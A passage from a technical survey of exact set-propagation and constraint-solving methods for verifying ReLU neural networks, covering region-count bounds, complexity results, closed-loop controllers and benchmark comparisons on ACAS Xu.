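SpaceScanner, an earlier tool, cuts the input space into polytopes by recording the conditions that hold along each path. For a study of how robust ACAS Xu is to random disturbances, Boetius and colleagues report mean times of 33 minutes for SpaceScanner and 21 seconds for PV. The programs differ in much more than the shape of their pieces, and PV benefits from modern bound propagation. Still, the result shows that computing a probability doesn't require the exact output set.

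Random sampling is simpler than either method. Running the two-neuron network on 100,000 random inputs would estimate the probability to within about 0.002 with 95% confidence. Sampling is less useful for very rare violations. If 100,000 samples contain none, the probability could still be about 3 in 100,000, which may be far too high for an aircraft. PV's bounds hold with certainty, apart from rounding errors, which Boetius and colleagues do not account for.

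### Why counting is harder than finding

In *The #DNN-Verification Problem*, Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023) consider how many inputs violate a property. They treat the inputs as points on a finite grid and prove that counting the violations is #P-complete. #P is the class of problems that count the solutions to problems in NP. Counting solutions is at least as hard as deciding whether any exist, because the count also settles that question. It can be much harder. For example, if every clause of a logical formula has only two terms, a computer can find a solution in polynomial time, but counting the solutions is #P-complete.

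Because 3-SAT can be translated into networks, this difficulty also arises in verification. If the grid contains only 0 and 1 for each input coordinate, each solution of the formula corresponds to exactly one unsafe input. A program that counts unsafe inputs therefore also counts the formula's solutions, a standard #P-complete problem.

Counting unsafe inputs requires checking the whole input set, while a search for one can stop as soon as it finds it. Marzari and colleagues count them by running an ordinary verifier twice on each box, once to look for an unsafe input and once to look for a safe one. If either search finds nothing, the box is entirely safe or entirely unsafe, and they can add up its points. Otherwise, they cut the box in half and repeat. In a small example with 10,201 grid points, they found that 8,951 (87.7%) were unsafe.

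Exact counting quickly becomes impractical. On networks with two inputs and two hidden layers of 32 ReLUs, it took between 196 and 234 minutes. With five or ten inputs, it didn't finish in 24 hours, and neither did the count for property 2 on any of the five ACAS Xu networks in the main comparison. These runs used an early branch-and-bound verifier, so a faster one would probably shorten the times considerably. But a faster verifier wouldn't reduce the number of boxes along the edge of the unsafe set, which also grows quickly with the number of inputs.

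Marzari and colleagues therefore also give a randomised method, CountingProVe. It repeatedly cuts the input set so that each side contains about half of a sample of unsafe points, and keeps one side at random. When the remaining box is small enough, it counts the unsafe inputs in that box exactly and uses that count to calculate a limit for the whole input set. On ACAS Xu network 2-7, it took 240 minutes to place the share of unsafe inputs between 2.35% and 5.22%, with at least 99% confidence. Plain sampling gives a narrower interval here at the same confidence with 100,000 random inputs, which a computer can run through a network of this size in about a second.

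The hardness proof relies on networks with many inputs. Froese and colleagues showed that enumerating the regions takes polynomial time when the number of inputs and the number of layers are fixed. Computing the volume of each region also takes polynomial time in that case. An exact probability is therefore a reasonable goal for some small controllers, but generally not for an image classifier in which every pixel may vary.

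### Networks in a control loop

A network that steers a vehicle affects its own next input, so you learn little about where the vehicle ends up by verifying a property of one decision. Set propagation extends naturally to multiple steps because the set of possible states after one step becomes the input set for the next.

The calculation must keep each control action paired with its state. Suppose a state x starts between −1 and 1, the controller outputs u = −ReLU(x), and the next state is x + u. A positive state goes to 0 and a negative one stays where it is, so the next state lies between −1 and 0. A tool that keeps only the separate ranges of x and u must include the impossible pair x = −1 and u = −1, so it computes a range of −2 to 1. The error grows at every step, and after ten steps the range is −11 to 1. Star sets avoid this because they express both x and u in terms of the same α.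 Tran and colleagues give this as the reason NNV's star sets avoid the rapidly growing errors of its polytope method in closed loops.

One test of NNV used a neural-network cruise controller with five layers of 20 neurons. The car in front brakes suddenly, and for the next five seconds (50 control steps) the controller must keep a distance of at least 10 metres plus 1.4 times its car's speed in metres per second. For a linear model of the two cars, NNV can compute the exact set of states at every step. The system was safe when the front car started at 29 to 30 metres per second, but unsafe when it started below 27. In the unsafe cases, the exact method can also return every starting state that leads to a violation.

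Adding a small friction term makes the model non-linear, and NNV can then compute only enlarged sets. These can prove safety but not a violation, so when they overlap the unsafe states, the tool runs 1,000 random simulations to look for a violation. The system with friction was unsafe in every case tested. Tran and colleagues found this surprising, and suggest that the controller performed poorly because they had trained it on the model without friction.

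A solver can join several steps into one long network. It copies the controller and the model of the vehicle once per step and connects each copy's output to the next copy's input. For the cruise controller, 50 steps produce about 5,000 ReLUs. Yang and colleagues ran four smaller problems of this kind, each with three inputs. They compared their face-lattice tool with NNV and with Marabou, the successor of Reluplex, using a limit of ten hours:

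| Problem | ReLUs | Output sets | Face lattices | NNV | Marabou |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| N11 | 1,427 | 25,312 | 449 s | 1,824 s | timed out |
| N12 | 2,292 | 25,312 | 837 s | 1,690 s | timed out |
| N13 | 3,057 | 462,833 | 20,033 s | timed out | timed out |
| N14 | 3,822 | 236,062 | 13,991 s | timed out | timed out |

N12 has 865 more ReLUs than N11 but no more output sets, so the extra layers didn't split any of the sets. A solver benefits less from the lack of splits if its relaxation makes those neurons look unstable. Marabou was about five times as fast as the face-lattice method on a network with a single hidden layer of 1,000 neurons, so its difficulty with the joined networks may have come from their depth. The experiment dates from 2020 and doesn't show how a current GPU solver would perform.

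A solver can also work one step at a time if it replaces the exact set of states with bounds in a few chosen directions. In the example with u = −ReLU(x), it can minimise and maximise x + u directly, which gives the correct range of −1 to 0. With several state variables, it might bound each one and some of their differences. The resulting polytope is easy to pass to the next step, but it usually contains some unreachable states, which can lead to more of them in later steps.

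Both approaches cover a limited number of steps, but a barrier function can prove safety for all time. It is a function b of the state that is negative at every unsafe state, and the proof shows that a system that starts with b ≥ 0 can keep b ≥ 0. It is enough to check that at every point where b = 0, some permitted control action keeps b from decreasing. If b is a ReLU network, it is affine on each region, so a verifier can check this boundary region by region. It also needs to check where regions meet, because b changes slope there.

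*SEEV* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2024) reduces the number of regions such a proof has to cover. Its training method penalises differences between the on/off patterns of nearby boundary points, so that fewer regions touch the boundary. The verifier then enumerates only the boundary regions, moving from one to the next. In each region it first tries a quick test that is sufficient for safety, and it solves the exact, possibly non-linear problem only if that test fails.

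### Exact output ranges

Users who only want to know the lowest and highest value of each output don't need the full output set. A mixed-integer program can minimise and maximise the output directly. On the two-neuron network, it would return 0 and 2, the same range as the four star sets.

Yang and colleagues object that when a network has several outputs, such programs produce only a box, because they find each output's range separately. If the two-neuron network returned h₁ and h₂ instead of their sum, each would range from 0 to 2. The box would include the point (2, 2), although h₁ + h₂ never exceeds 2. The exact output set would be a triangle with half the area of the box. But a solver can also maximise h₁ + h₂, and adding that bound reduces the box to the triangle.

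Extra bounds of this kind can't reproduce every shape. Suppose a network returns both x and |x| for x between −1 and 1. Its outputs form a V, and any set of linear bounds that contains the V also contains the area between its arms, including the point (0, 0.5). The exact star sets are the two arms, so they exclude this point. A solver can also exclude it, but only if a user runs a query about that point.

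Reducing an output set to ranges can also discard information that a user needs. *Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods* (Wang, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues, 2026) uses star sets to test whether changes to selected pixels could make a classifier confuse one particular class with another, such as a stop sign with a 60 km/h sign. It reduces the output set to one range per class and requires the lowest score of the correct class to be above the highest score of the other. Passing this test proves that those changes can't cause the confusion, but the test can fail even when the confusion is impossible. If one score is x + 1 and the other is x, with x between −1 and 1, their ranges are 0 to 2 and −1 to 1. The ranges overlap even though the first score is always higher by 1. The original star set contains this relationship, and a solver can find it by minimising the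 difference between the two scores.

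## How network shape and input dimension set the number of regions

Exact set propagation has to visit every region of a safe network, so the number of regions largely determines whether it finishes. An ACAS Xu network has about 2 × 10^90 possible on/off patterns, yet nnenum found only 484,555 paths on one instance. Much of this difference comes from the network having only five inputs.

### One hidden layer

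A ReLU in the first hidden layer switches between off and on where wx + b = 0. With two inputs this boundary is a line, with three it is a plane, and in general it is a hyperplane, a flat surface with one dimension fewer than the input space. Together, these hyperplanes cut the input space into regions.

Let R(n, d) be the largest number of regions that n hyperplanes can create in d dimensions. Suppose n − 1 of them are already in place. They cut the next hyperplane into at most R(n − 1, d − 1) pieces, and each piece divides one existing region in two. Therefore

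R(n, d) = R(n − 1, d) + R(n − 1, d − 1).

With no hyperplanes there is one region, and the rule then gives

R(n, d) = C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, d),

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i hyperplanes from n. For the two-neuron network, this is 1 + 2 + 1 = 4, the number of triangles in its input square. A third line that crossed both diagonals at different points would be in three pieces, so the total would rise to seven.

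For 300 ReLUs in one hidden layer, the bound depends heavily on the number of inputs:

| Inputs | Largest possible number of regions |
|---|---|
| 1 | 301 |
| 2 | 45,151 |
| 3 | 4,500,251 |
| 4 | about 3.4 × 10^8 |
| 5 | about 2.0 × 10^10 |
| 10 | about 1.4 × 10^18 |
| 300 or more | 2^300, about 2 × 10^90 |

For a fixed input dimension d, the bound grows roughly as n^d/d!, which is polynomial in the number of neurons n. It reaches 2^n only when there are at least as many inputs as neurons.

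Randomly placed hyperplanes almost always reach this bound over the whole input space, but an input box usually contains only some of the regions. Xu and colleagues trained a network with two inputs and 20 hidden ReLUs and counted 91 regions in the square from −1 to 1, compared with a bound of 211 for the whole plane. Each line that enters the square adds one region, and so does each point inside it where two lines cross. If all 20 lines enter the square, a count of 91 means that only 70 of their 190 crossing points lie inside it.

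A neuron whose hyperplane misses the box is stable, so n can be the number of unstable neurons. Similarly, d can be the number of inputs that vary. Property 4 of ACAS Xu fixes one of the five inputs, which lowers the one-layer figure by a factor of about 60. Each VGG19 input set with a single generator is a line segment in a space of about 150,000 pixel values, so d is 1.

With one hidden layer and few inputs, a verifier can find the network's maximum over a box without computing the regions. The maximum always occurs at a corner of some region, where d boundaries meet (for d inputs), counting the faces of the box as boundaries. Soltanalian used this to maximise networks with three inputs and 32 ReLUs. The 32 ReLU planes and the box's six faces form 8,436 triples, so the method only had to find the point where each triple meets and run the network on the points inside the box. With 300 ReLUs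 there would be about 4.7 million triples, which is still manageable.

### What depth changes

The boundary of a neuron in a deeper layer is flat within each region formed by the earlier layers but bends where it crosses into the next region. It can therefore turn back and cut regions that a hyperplane would miss.

A network with one input x between 0 and 1 shows how much this can matter. Let each layer compute

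t(x) = 2 ReLU(x) − 4 ReLU(x − 0.5)

and pass the result to the next layer as its input. The function t rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0, so it crosses 0.5 twice. The switching neuron in the second layer therefore splits both existing regions. Each further layer doubles the count again, and ten layers with 20 neurons produce 1,024 regions. A single hidden layer with 20 neurons and one input has at most 21.

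A deep network has at most as many regions as the product of its one-layer bounds, since each layer can cut every existing region into at most R(n, d) pieces. ACAS Xu has five inputs and six layers of 50 neurons, so its bound is R(50, 5) = 2,369,936 raised to the sixth power, or about 1.8 × 10^38. *Bounding and Counting Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (2017) gives a sharper bound for networks with narrow layers. If only two neurons in a layer are on, everything after that layer depends on two numbers, so later layers cut a set with at most two dimensions. But the layers of ACAS Xu are ten times as wide as its input, and the sharper formula also gives about 1.8 × 10^38.

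The one-layer maximum of 2.0 × 10^10 regions therefore may not hold for ACAS Xu, even though both networks have 300 ReLUs. According to a lower bound quoted in *On the Number of Linear Regions of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020), the weights of a network with five inputs and six layers of 50 ReLUs can be chosen to produce at least 10^5 × 2,369,936 regions, about 12 times the one-layer maximum.

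| 300 ReLUs and five inputs | Regions |
|---|---|
| All on/off patterns | 2 × 10^90 |
| Upper bound for six layers of 50 | 1.8 × 10^38 |
| Reached by some network with six layers of 50 | at least 2.4 × 10^11 |
| Upper bound for one layer of 300 | 2.0 × 10^10 |
| Found by nnenum for property 2 on one ACAS Xu network | 484,555 |

### Counts in practice

The ten-layer example depends on carefully chosen weights. If its output weights were 1 and −2 instead of 2 and −4, t would peak at 0.5, no later neuron would switch, and the network would have two regions however deep it was. *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* (Hanin and Rolnick, 2019) gives a general reason why such networks are rare. A neuron adds many regions only if its input crosses zero many times, which requires either very steep slopes or slopes closely coordinated with the neuron's bias. The function in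 the example has a slope of 1,024 after ten layers.

They prove that in networks with random weights, the average number of regions per unit of volume in a large enough cube is at most

(Tn)^d / d!

where n counts the neurons in all layers together and is at least d. T depends on how steep the neurons' inputs are and how tightly the biases cluster. Depth enters only through T, which stays moderate in wide networks. A less formal argument by Hanin and Rolnick suggests about n^d/d! regions over the whole input space, whether the neurons are in one layer or ten. For ACAS Xu this again gives 2.0 × 10^10, so the one-layer figure is a reasonable guess for a typical network of that size, although it is not a bound.

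Training could undo this, because the proof doesn't guarantee that T stays small as the weights change. So Hanin and Rolnick counted regions while training networks with three layers of 32 neurons. For this size, the estimate is 96 regions along a line and 4,608 in a plane. The counts barely changed during training on a standard set of handwritten digits. Networks were also trained to memorise digits with random labels and random points in the plane, tasks where extra regions should help, but the counts still stayed within a small multiple of their starting values. These experiments used small networks and counted regions along lines and in planes, so they are weaker evidence about the full input space of a larger network.

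The number of regions depends as much on the size of the input box as on the network. If regions are spread evenly, halving every side of a box with five inputs cuts the count by a factor of about 32, until only a few regions are left. Yang and colleagues' control problem N11 has 1,427 ReLUs and three inputs, so the estimate for the whole input space, n^d/d!, is about 480 million regions, but its input set produced only 25,312 output sets.

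Formulas based on shape can't distinguish two networks with the same layer sizes, as Serra and Ramalingam point out in *Empirical Bounds on Linear Regions of Deep Rectifier Networks* (2018). They estimate the count for a particular trained network by encoding it as a mixed-integer program and sampling its on/off patterns with random hash functions. This gives a lower bound that holds with high probability. The bound is usually of a similar order of magnitude to the exact count and is much faster to compute. A user could check it before deciding whether to start enumeration. For exact counts, *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* (2025) lists methods that move from one region to its neighbours and others that use mixed-integer programming.

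Many papers count "linear regions", the largest connected areas where the output follows one formula. If every neuron in the last hidden layer is off, the output is constant, and neighbouring regions where this happens merge into one linear region. Set propagation still processes them separately, so published counts of linear regions can understate the number of regions it processes.

### Guarantees for a fixed number of inputs

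In *Bounding the Complexity of Formally Verifying Neural Networks*, Ferlez and Shoukry (2020) use the one-layer bound to guarantee a verifier's running time. The verifier lists the regions of a network with one hidden layer and solves linear programs in each. Ignoring factors that depend only on the numbers of inputs and outputs, it solves at most about n^(d+2)/d! programs per output inequality. For a fixed input dimension d, the running time is polynomial in the number of neurons n, but the exponent grows with d.

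Ferlez and Shoukry prove a similar result for two-level lattice networks. These compute a list of affine functions, take the minimum within each of several groups, and output the largest of those minima. The output switches from one affine function to another only where the two are equal, so N functions give about N²/2 hyperplanes, and the exponent of N in the running time is 2d + 3. Ferlez and Shoukry caution that converting a deep network to this form can make it exponentially larger. The 20-neuron example above follows a different affine function on each of its 1,024 regions, so an equivalent lattice network would need at least 1,024 of them.

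For ordinary deep networks, Froese and colleagues bound the enumeration time by n^(dL) multiplied by a polynomial in the size of the input file, where d is the number of inputs and L is the number of hidden layers. For ACAS Xu, the exponent dL is 30. Froese and colleagues also asked whether a better algorithm could remove d from the exponent of n. A running time of 2^d × n³, for example, would still grow exponentially with d, but at n = 1,000 and d = 5 it would be about 30,000 times shorter than n^d.

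No such algorithm exists, even for one hidden layer, unless a widely believed assumption about the difficulty of 3-SAT is false. The proof uses a graph whose nodes each have one of k colours. The problem is to find a clique, a set of nodes that are all connected to one another, with one node of every colour. Froese and colleagues build a network with one input per colour and number the nodes so that no two pairs have the same sum. For two colours, the red nodes might be 1 and 2 and the blue nodes 4 and 8, with edges from 1 to 8 and from 2 to 4. The network adds one point for each input that equals a node's number, and another if the two inputs add up to the sum for an edge, here 9 or 6. The inputs 1 and 8 score three points, while 1 and 4 score only two because no edge has the sum 5.

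With k colours, the output reaches its maximum of k + C(k, 2) only if the graph contains the required clique. Otherwise it is at least 1 lower. A verifier that avoided the exponent d would therefore find cliques faster than is possible under the assumption. The result does not rule out reducing the exponent by a constant factor, for example to d/2, which would be a large improvement for five inputs.

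Froese and colleagues show that if depth is unlimited, verification is NP-hard even with a single input, because the early layers can unpack that input into many choices. For example, the digits of 407 can stand for the choices 4, 0 and 7. A controller unrolled over many time steps is also a deep network with few inputs, but nothing suggests that such networks usually resemble the networks in the hardness proof.

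These limits also apply to constraint solvers, since a solver that always gives the right answer would find the cliques too. But on many networks, pruning keeps a solver far from this worst case.

### Input splitting depends on dimension too

Constraint solving is also easier with few inputs. Suppose a neuron adds up d inputs with equal weights, each with the same range. Halving the range of one input narrows the neuron's range by 1/(2d). This is 10% for the five inputs of ACAS Xu, but 0.06% for the 784 pixels of a small greyscale image. Halving the neuron's range takes one cut along every input, which produces 2^5 = 32 boxes for ACAS Xu and about 10^236 for the image.

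ReLU splitting doesn't have this problem, so it suits images better. Bunel and colleagues found that rules for choosing input cuts are slow with many inputs or ineffective on convolutional networks. With few inputs, a verifier can use either kind of split, so low input dimension helps solvers as well as enumeration.

ReLU splitting also has a weakness when a network has few input dimensions and many neurons. Almost all on/off patterns then match no input, so a solver with a loose relaxation may waste many splits on empty branches.

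### Two contrasting networks

Two hypothetical networks illustrate the effect of shape and allow a comparison with competition results. The wide one has two inputs and two hidden layers of 1,000 ReLUs, most of them unstable. The worst-case bound is about 2.5 × 10^11 regions, but the estimate n^d/d! gives 2 million. Bak and colleagues' 48-core server processed about 32,000 ACAS Xu paths per second. At that speed, 2 million paths would take about a minute. Layers this wide would be much slower to process, but exact set propagation should still finish. ReLU splitting should do badly, because fixing one of 2,000 neurons barely tightens the output bounds and most combinations of neuron signs contain no inputs.

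The main alternative to enumeration here is input splitting. Cutting the input square into 100 × 100 boxes gives 10,000 subproblems. The boundary of a first-layer neuron is a straight line, which crosses at most 199 of these boxes, so a box has on average at most 20 unstable first-layer neurons, compared with up to 1,000 for the whole square. If the margin is wide, the bounds on these boxes should be tight enough, and input splitting should be faster than enumeration. But input splitting needs more boxes as the margin narrows, so at some point enumeration should become faster.

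The other network classifies images with 784 pixels, all of which may vary, but by so little that only 12 of its neurons are unstable. These neurons have at most 2^12 = 4,096 activation patterns, which limits the number of regions far more usefully than the number of inputs does. Both routes should finish, but the solver should be faster. If the margin exceeds the combined relaxation error of the 12 neurons, the solver needs no splits. Set propagation uses star sets with 784 generators, so each linear program has 784 variables, and each set takes about 11.5 MB if a layer has 256 neurons.

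The difference in running time between the two routes should grow quickly as the permitted change to each pixel grows. Bunel and colleagues stress that both this change and the size of the network affect how difficult a property is to verify. With 40 unstable neurons, the exact reachable set method could have to follow about 10^12 paths, which would take more than a year even at the speed the server reached on ACAS Xu. A solver could still prove the same property without splitting if the margin were wide enough.

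## Direct comparisons on ACAS Xu and other small networks

Region counts explain why exact set propagation can finish on a network with five inputs, but only timed runs show whether it is faster than a constraint solver. Most of these runs date from 2019 to 2021 and use ACAS Xu. The results also depend on processors, time limits and implementation, and in some comparisons changing one of these reverses which route does better.

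### Star sets and face lattices against Reluplex

In 2019, Tran and colleagues reported that their exact star-set method was on average about 19 times faster than Reluplex on ACAS Xu. It was also more than 70 times faster than propagation with plain polytopes. They ran the comparison with Reluplex on a multi-core machine, but Reluplex uses only one core, so some of the speedup came from the extra cores.

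Yang and colleagues ran a wider comparison in 2020, covering properties 1 to 4 on all 45 networks. They used a desktop computer and allowed five hours per instance. Reluplex and the ordinary version of Marabou ran on one processor, and the other tools had eight:

| Tool | Processors | Solved, of 180 | Property 3, total | Property 4, total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reluplex | 1 | 161 | 28,454 s | 11,880 s |
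| Marabou | 1 | 170 | 19,466 s | 8,470 s |
| Marabou, parallel mode | 8 | 177 | over 56,322 s | 25,110 s |
| NNV, exact star sets | 8 | 118 | 7,457 s | 1,157 s |
| ReluVal | 8 | 180 | 759 s | 56 s |
| Face lattices | 8 | 180 | 511 s | 296 s |

On property 3, the face-lattice tool was 56 times as fast as Reluplex. Even with a perfect speedup from eight processors, Reluplex would have taken seven times as long as the face-lattice tool on property 3 and five times as long on property 4. Enumeration therefore beat the early SMT solvers on these properties, but by a much smaller margin than the difference in raw times.

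It did not clearly beat ReluVal, which took 29,301 seconds over all four properties, compared with 32,374 for the face-lattice tool.

One of the 161 answers from Reluplex was wrong. On network 1-7, Reluplex reported a counterexample to property 2, which forbids "clear of conflict" from having the highest score. When Yang and colleagues checked the output, the "clear of conflict" score was about 0 and the other four were between 0.18 and 0.30.

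Marabou's speed also depended on its settings. Its parallel mode cuts the input box into parts and solves them separately, but on properties 3 and 4 it was slower than the ordinary version running on one processor. Yang and colleagues used the default number of cuts and note that the best number varies by network.

The comparison also included three networks with two inputs and one hidden layer. Two of these had 500 neurons and produced 4,339 and 16,760 output sets. The face-lattice tool finished them in 8 and 25 seconds, compared with 15 and 36 for parallel Marabou. The third had 1,000 neurons and produced 192,709 output sets. Marabou finished it in 157 seconds, compared with 803 for the face-lattice tool.

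### Enumeration against Neurify

Neurify, the successor of ReluVal, was a stronger opponent. Bak and colleagues compared it with nnenum, Marabou and NNV on a laptop with six cores, with a limit of ten minutes per instance. nnenum ran 12 threads and Marabou 12 parallel workers. Their published times give these totals:

| Tool | Property 1 | Property 2 | Property 3 | Property 4 | Solved, of 180 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
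| nnenum | 45 | 45 | 45 | 45 | 180 |
| Neurify | 45 | 38 | 45 | 45 | 173 |
| Marabou | 15 | 24 | 32 | 41 | 112 |
| NNV | 0 | 0 | 45 | 45 | 90 |

nnenum was the first tool to solve all 180 instances within ten minutes each on an ordinary laptop. But Neurify was faster on 147 of them, and nnenum on only 29, with four ties in the rounded times.

Neurify was fastest on every network for property 1, whose unsafe set is distant. It took about 281 seconds in total, compared with 4,695 for nnenum. Bak and colleagues find this property strange to check because it limits the absolute value of a score, while the system chooses its advisory by comparing scores.

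Which tool solved more instances depends on the time limit. The 2026 competition allows 116 seconds per instance, and under that limit the same laptop times would have put Neurify ahead:

| Time limit | nnenum | Neurify |
|---|---|---|
| 10 s | 127 | 152 |
| 116 s | 162 | 172 |
| 600 s | 180 | 173 |

Bak and colleagues then leave out property 1 and report that nnenum outperforms Neurify once the analysis takes more than about two seconds. This holds if the tools are compared by how many instances they finish within a given time. Within two seconds, nnenum solved 108 of the remaining 135 instances and Neurify solved 104, and nnenum's lead grew with more time.

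Which tool is faster on hard instances depends on which tool's running time is used to define "hard". Neurify took more than two seconds, or timed out, on 31 of the 135 instances, and nnenum was faster on 24 of those. nnenum took more than two seconds on 27 instances, and Neurify was faster on 17 of those.

The difference in worst cases holds under either way of counting. On properties 2 to 4, nnenum took at most 125 seconds, while Neurify reached the ten-minute limit seven times.

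Five of Neurify's seven timeouts were on networks that violate property 2. Neurify found 29 of the 39 violations of that property within 0.2 seconds, much less time than nnenum needs to start, but it missed these five, which nnenum found in 1 to 24 seconds. A search guided by gradients can apparently get stuck in the wrong part of the input set, whereas enumeration works through the paths in a fixed order and may find a violation early.

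Extra threads make the search time depend even more on luck. On network 2-9, nnenum took 94 seconds to find a violation with one thread and 2 seconds with 12, a much larger speedup than 12 threads can give a full enumeration. Presumably one of the threads started near an unsafe path.

The remaining properties each apply to one network. Property 6 covers two separate input boxes, which Bak and colleagues ran one at a time. Times are in seconds:

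| Property | Verdict | nnenum | Neurify | NNV | Marabou |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | safe | 13 | 12 | 671 | 1,969 |
| 6, first box | safe | 67 | 3 | 6,230 | 12,425 |
| 6, second box | safe | 76 | 1 | 7,612 | 17,755 |
| 7 | violated | 5,948 | 804 | no result | no result |
| 8 | violated | 0.7 | 64 | no result | no result |
| 9 | safe | 88 | 393 | 12,576 | 15,235 |
| 10 | safe | 12 | 1 | 457 | 2,795 |

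Neurify easily beat nnenum on property 7, which has hundreds of millions of paths. Property 9 has only 338,600 paths, so nnenum could visit them all before Neurify finished refining its bounds.

Bak and colleagues also ran ERAN, a verifier that combines zonotopes with mixed-integer programming, on property 9. It took 318 seconds. Its developers had programmed it to first split the input set of this particular property into 6,300 parts. The 318 seconds don't include the time they spent finding that number, so the comparison favors ERAN, but ERAN was still slower than nnenum.

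NNV's relaxed mode, which keeps a single enlarged star set and never splits it, proved only 68 of the 180 instances. Exact enumeration also solved those 68 quickly. The largest difference in running time was 3.1 seconds for the exact method against 1.2 seconds for the enlarged set.

### How much the implementation matters

NNV was about 150 times slower than nnenum on property 9, although both followed the same paths. nnenum was more than four times faster than Neurify, but if NNV had been the only enumeration tool in the test, enumeration would have appeared 32 times slower than Neurify.

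The paper makes it possible to follow this reversal step by step, because Bak and colleagues timed each improvement separately. The last column below gives the times for property 3 on network 1-1, which is safe, so every version had to visit all the paths. Each row adds one change to the row above:

| Version of nnenum | Solved in ten minutes, of 180 | Property 3, network 1-1 |
|---|---|---|
| Depth-first search, with a separate test for each sign of a neuron | 124 | 526 s |
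| Minimum and maximum of each neuron instead | 131 | 232 s |
| A sample point, to save one of the two linear programs | 147 | 116 s |
| A zonotope estimate before any linear program | 147 | 80 s |
| Ranges for a whole layer at once | 152 | 58 s |
| Shrinking the zonotope after each split | 166 | 58 s |
| 12 threads | 180 | 12 s |

Neurify took 104 seconds on this instance. The first version of nnenum would have been five times slower, and the last version was almost nine times faster.

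Calculating the ranges for a whole layer at once saves work when sets split. If a neuron can't change sign on a set, it can't change sign on either half of that set, so one calculation before the split replaces two afterwards, or many more if the set splits several times before the tool reaches that neuron. However, some effort is wasted on neurons that turn out to be unstable.

The final row calls for some caution because nnenum solved 166 instances with one thread, seven fewer than Neurify. The 14 additional instances it solved with parallelism all belong to property 1, which Neurify handles best.

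The comparison may also have put nnenum at a disadvantage. It used a free linear programming solver, while some of the other tools used a commercial one that is probably faster. It also takes about 0.6 seconds to start Python, and Neurify, written in C++, can finish 80 instances in that time. On the other hand, Bak and colleagues chose their improvements by timing them on the same 180 instances used in the final comparison. They acknowledge the risk of overfitting, but argue that ACAS Xu resembles other control networks in size and number of inputs.

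A comparison across papers also hints at how much the programming matters. The face-lattice tool needed 31,312 seconds for property 1 on eight processors, while nnenum needed less than a sixth of that time with 12 threads on a laptop. The ratio is only rough because the machines differ. But both tools compute the exact output sets of the same networks, so the difference in time can't come from the choice between enumeration and constraint solving.

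Bak and colleagues also ran nnenum on image networks with thousands of neurons and hundreds of inputs, and it worked when the permitted change to the image was small enough. They nevertheless call path enumeration "the wrong approach for those systems" because the number of paths soon becomes too large. They did not expect better programming to solve this problem, and recommend relaxation with refinement instead.

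### What a combination of tools would gain

Neurify and nnenum are slow on different instances, so a user with both should do better than with either alone. In the published results, nnenum took about 88 minutes in total for the 180 instances. Neurify took about 85 minutes, counting each of its seven timeouts as ten minutes, and left those seven instances unsolved. If a user could always pick the faster tool in advance, the total would fall to about 11 minutes.

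No one can always pick the faster tool in advance, but a simple schedule gets much of the benefit. Running Neurify for one minute and then switching to nnenum would have solved all 180 instances in about 24 minutes. The one-minute switch was chosen after seeing the results, so a new set of networks might need a different one. Still, the calculation suggests that a user who can run both tools often doesn't need to decide which route is faster.

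It also helps explain why later tools mix the two within a single run.

### Checking whether two networks agree

Companies often compress a large network into a smaller one and want to know whether the two still behave alike. In *Geometric Path Enumeration for Equivalence Verification of Neural Networks* (2021), Teuber, Kleine Büning and colleagues adapted set propagation to this problem. They call two networks ε-equivalent if their outputs differ by less than ε for every input in the set. For classifiers, a weaker requirement is top-1 equivalence, which means that both networks always choose the same class.

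The method pushes a star set through the first network. For each output piece, it takes the part of the input set that produced the piece and pushes that part through the second network. Both outputs are then affine functions of the same α, so the method can subtract one from the other and find the largest difference with linear programs.

The two-neuron network shows why the pairing matters. Suppose we replace it with a single neuron that computes ReLU(2x₁). Both networks have outputs between 0 and 2, so the ranges alone prove only that the outputs differ by at most 2. Set propagation finds six pieces, and the outputs agree on the two where the original neurons are both on or both off. On the other four, the largest difference is 1, for example at (0, 1), where the original network returns 1 and the replacement returns 0. The two networks are therefore ε-equivalent for every ε above 1.

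Purely exact propagation took 54,390 seconds on the nine pairs of networks that Teuber and colleagues tested. They made the tool 35 times faster by relaxing some neurons and splitting only where the relaxation was too loose. It is hard to know when to stop splitting on each path. The tool wastes work if it relaxes so early that the check fails, or so late that it has already created sets it didn't need.

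The best rule was to expect one split fewer than on the previous path, which brought the total to 1,553 seconds. A more cautious rule, based on the largest number of splits so far, took 19,191 seconds. With perfect foresight the tool would have taken 635 seconds, so better guesses could still have saved a lot of time.

They compared the tool with an earlier method that encodes both networks in one mixed-integer program. Every run used a single thread, with a limit of three hours:

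| Second network in the pair | Inputs | Set propagation with relaxation | Mixed-integer program |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu 1-1, retrained | 5 | 167 s | timed out |
| ACAS Xu 1-1, smaller copy | 5 | 85 s | timed out |
| ACAS Xu 1-2, retrained | 5 | 327 s | timed out |
| ACAS Xu 1-2, smaller copy | 5 | 109 s | 320 s |
| Digits, large, ε-equivalence | 64 | 36 s | 20 s |
| Digits, small, same class | 64 | 14 s | 4 s |
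| Digits, medium, same class | 64 | 95 s | 4 s |
| Digits, large, same class | 64 | 13 s | 26 s |
| Digits, largest, same class | 64 | 707 s | 386 s |

Set propagation won all four ACAS Xu comparisons but lost four of the five on digit images, although these images have only 8 × 8 pixels. Teuber and colleagues found that their linear programs took about ten times as long on the digit networks. The number of constraints didn't explain this, so they suspect that the larger number of inputs is the cause.

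This is good evidence that input dimension matters, especially because each tool had one thread. But the winner is a hybrid, so the table doesn't show how exact enumeration alone would have done on each pair. The hybrid's running time also depends on the margin, whereas a full enumeration's would not. The hybrid took longer as ε became smaller. So did the mixed-integer program, which timed out on three of the four ACAS Xu pairs once ε was 0.05 or less.

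A third method, which propagates intervals through both networks together, is better when compression only rounds the weights. Corresponding neurons in the two networks then switch along almost the same boundaries, so set propagation splits twice in nearly the same place and creates extremely thin sets, which can cause numerical errors in the linear programs. On the retrained ACAS Xu networks, whose weights differ much more, the interval method was slower than set propagation and timed out for small ε.

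Teuber and colleagues also tested how well the tools find inputs where two networks disagree. Their tool found one in 890 of 900 cases within a two-minute limit, and the mixed-integer program found one in 305. They think the integer solver spends most of its time looking for a first consistent set of on/off choices, while set propagation settles these choices as it goes.

I give this result less weight than the proofs of equivalence. Each of the 900 input boxes was centred on a disagreement that random sampling had already found, so a program could have found all 900 by running both networks on the centre of each box.

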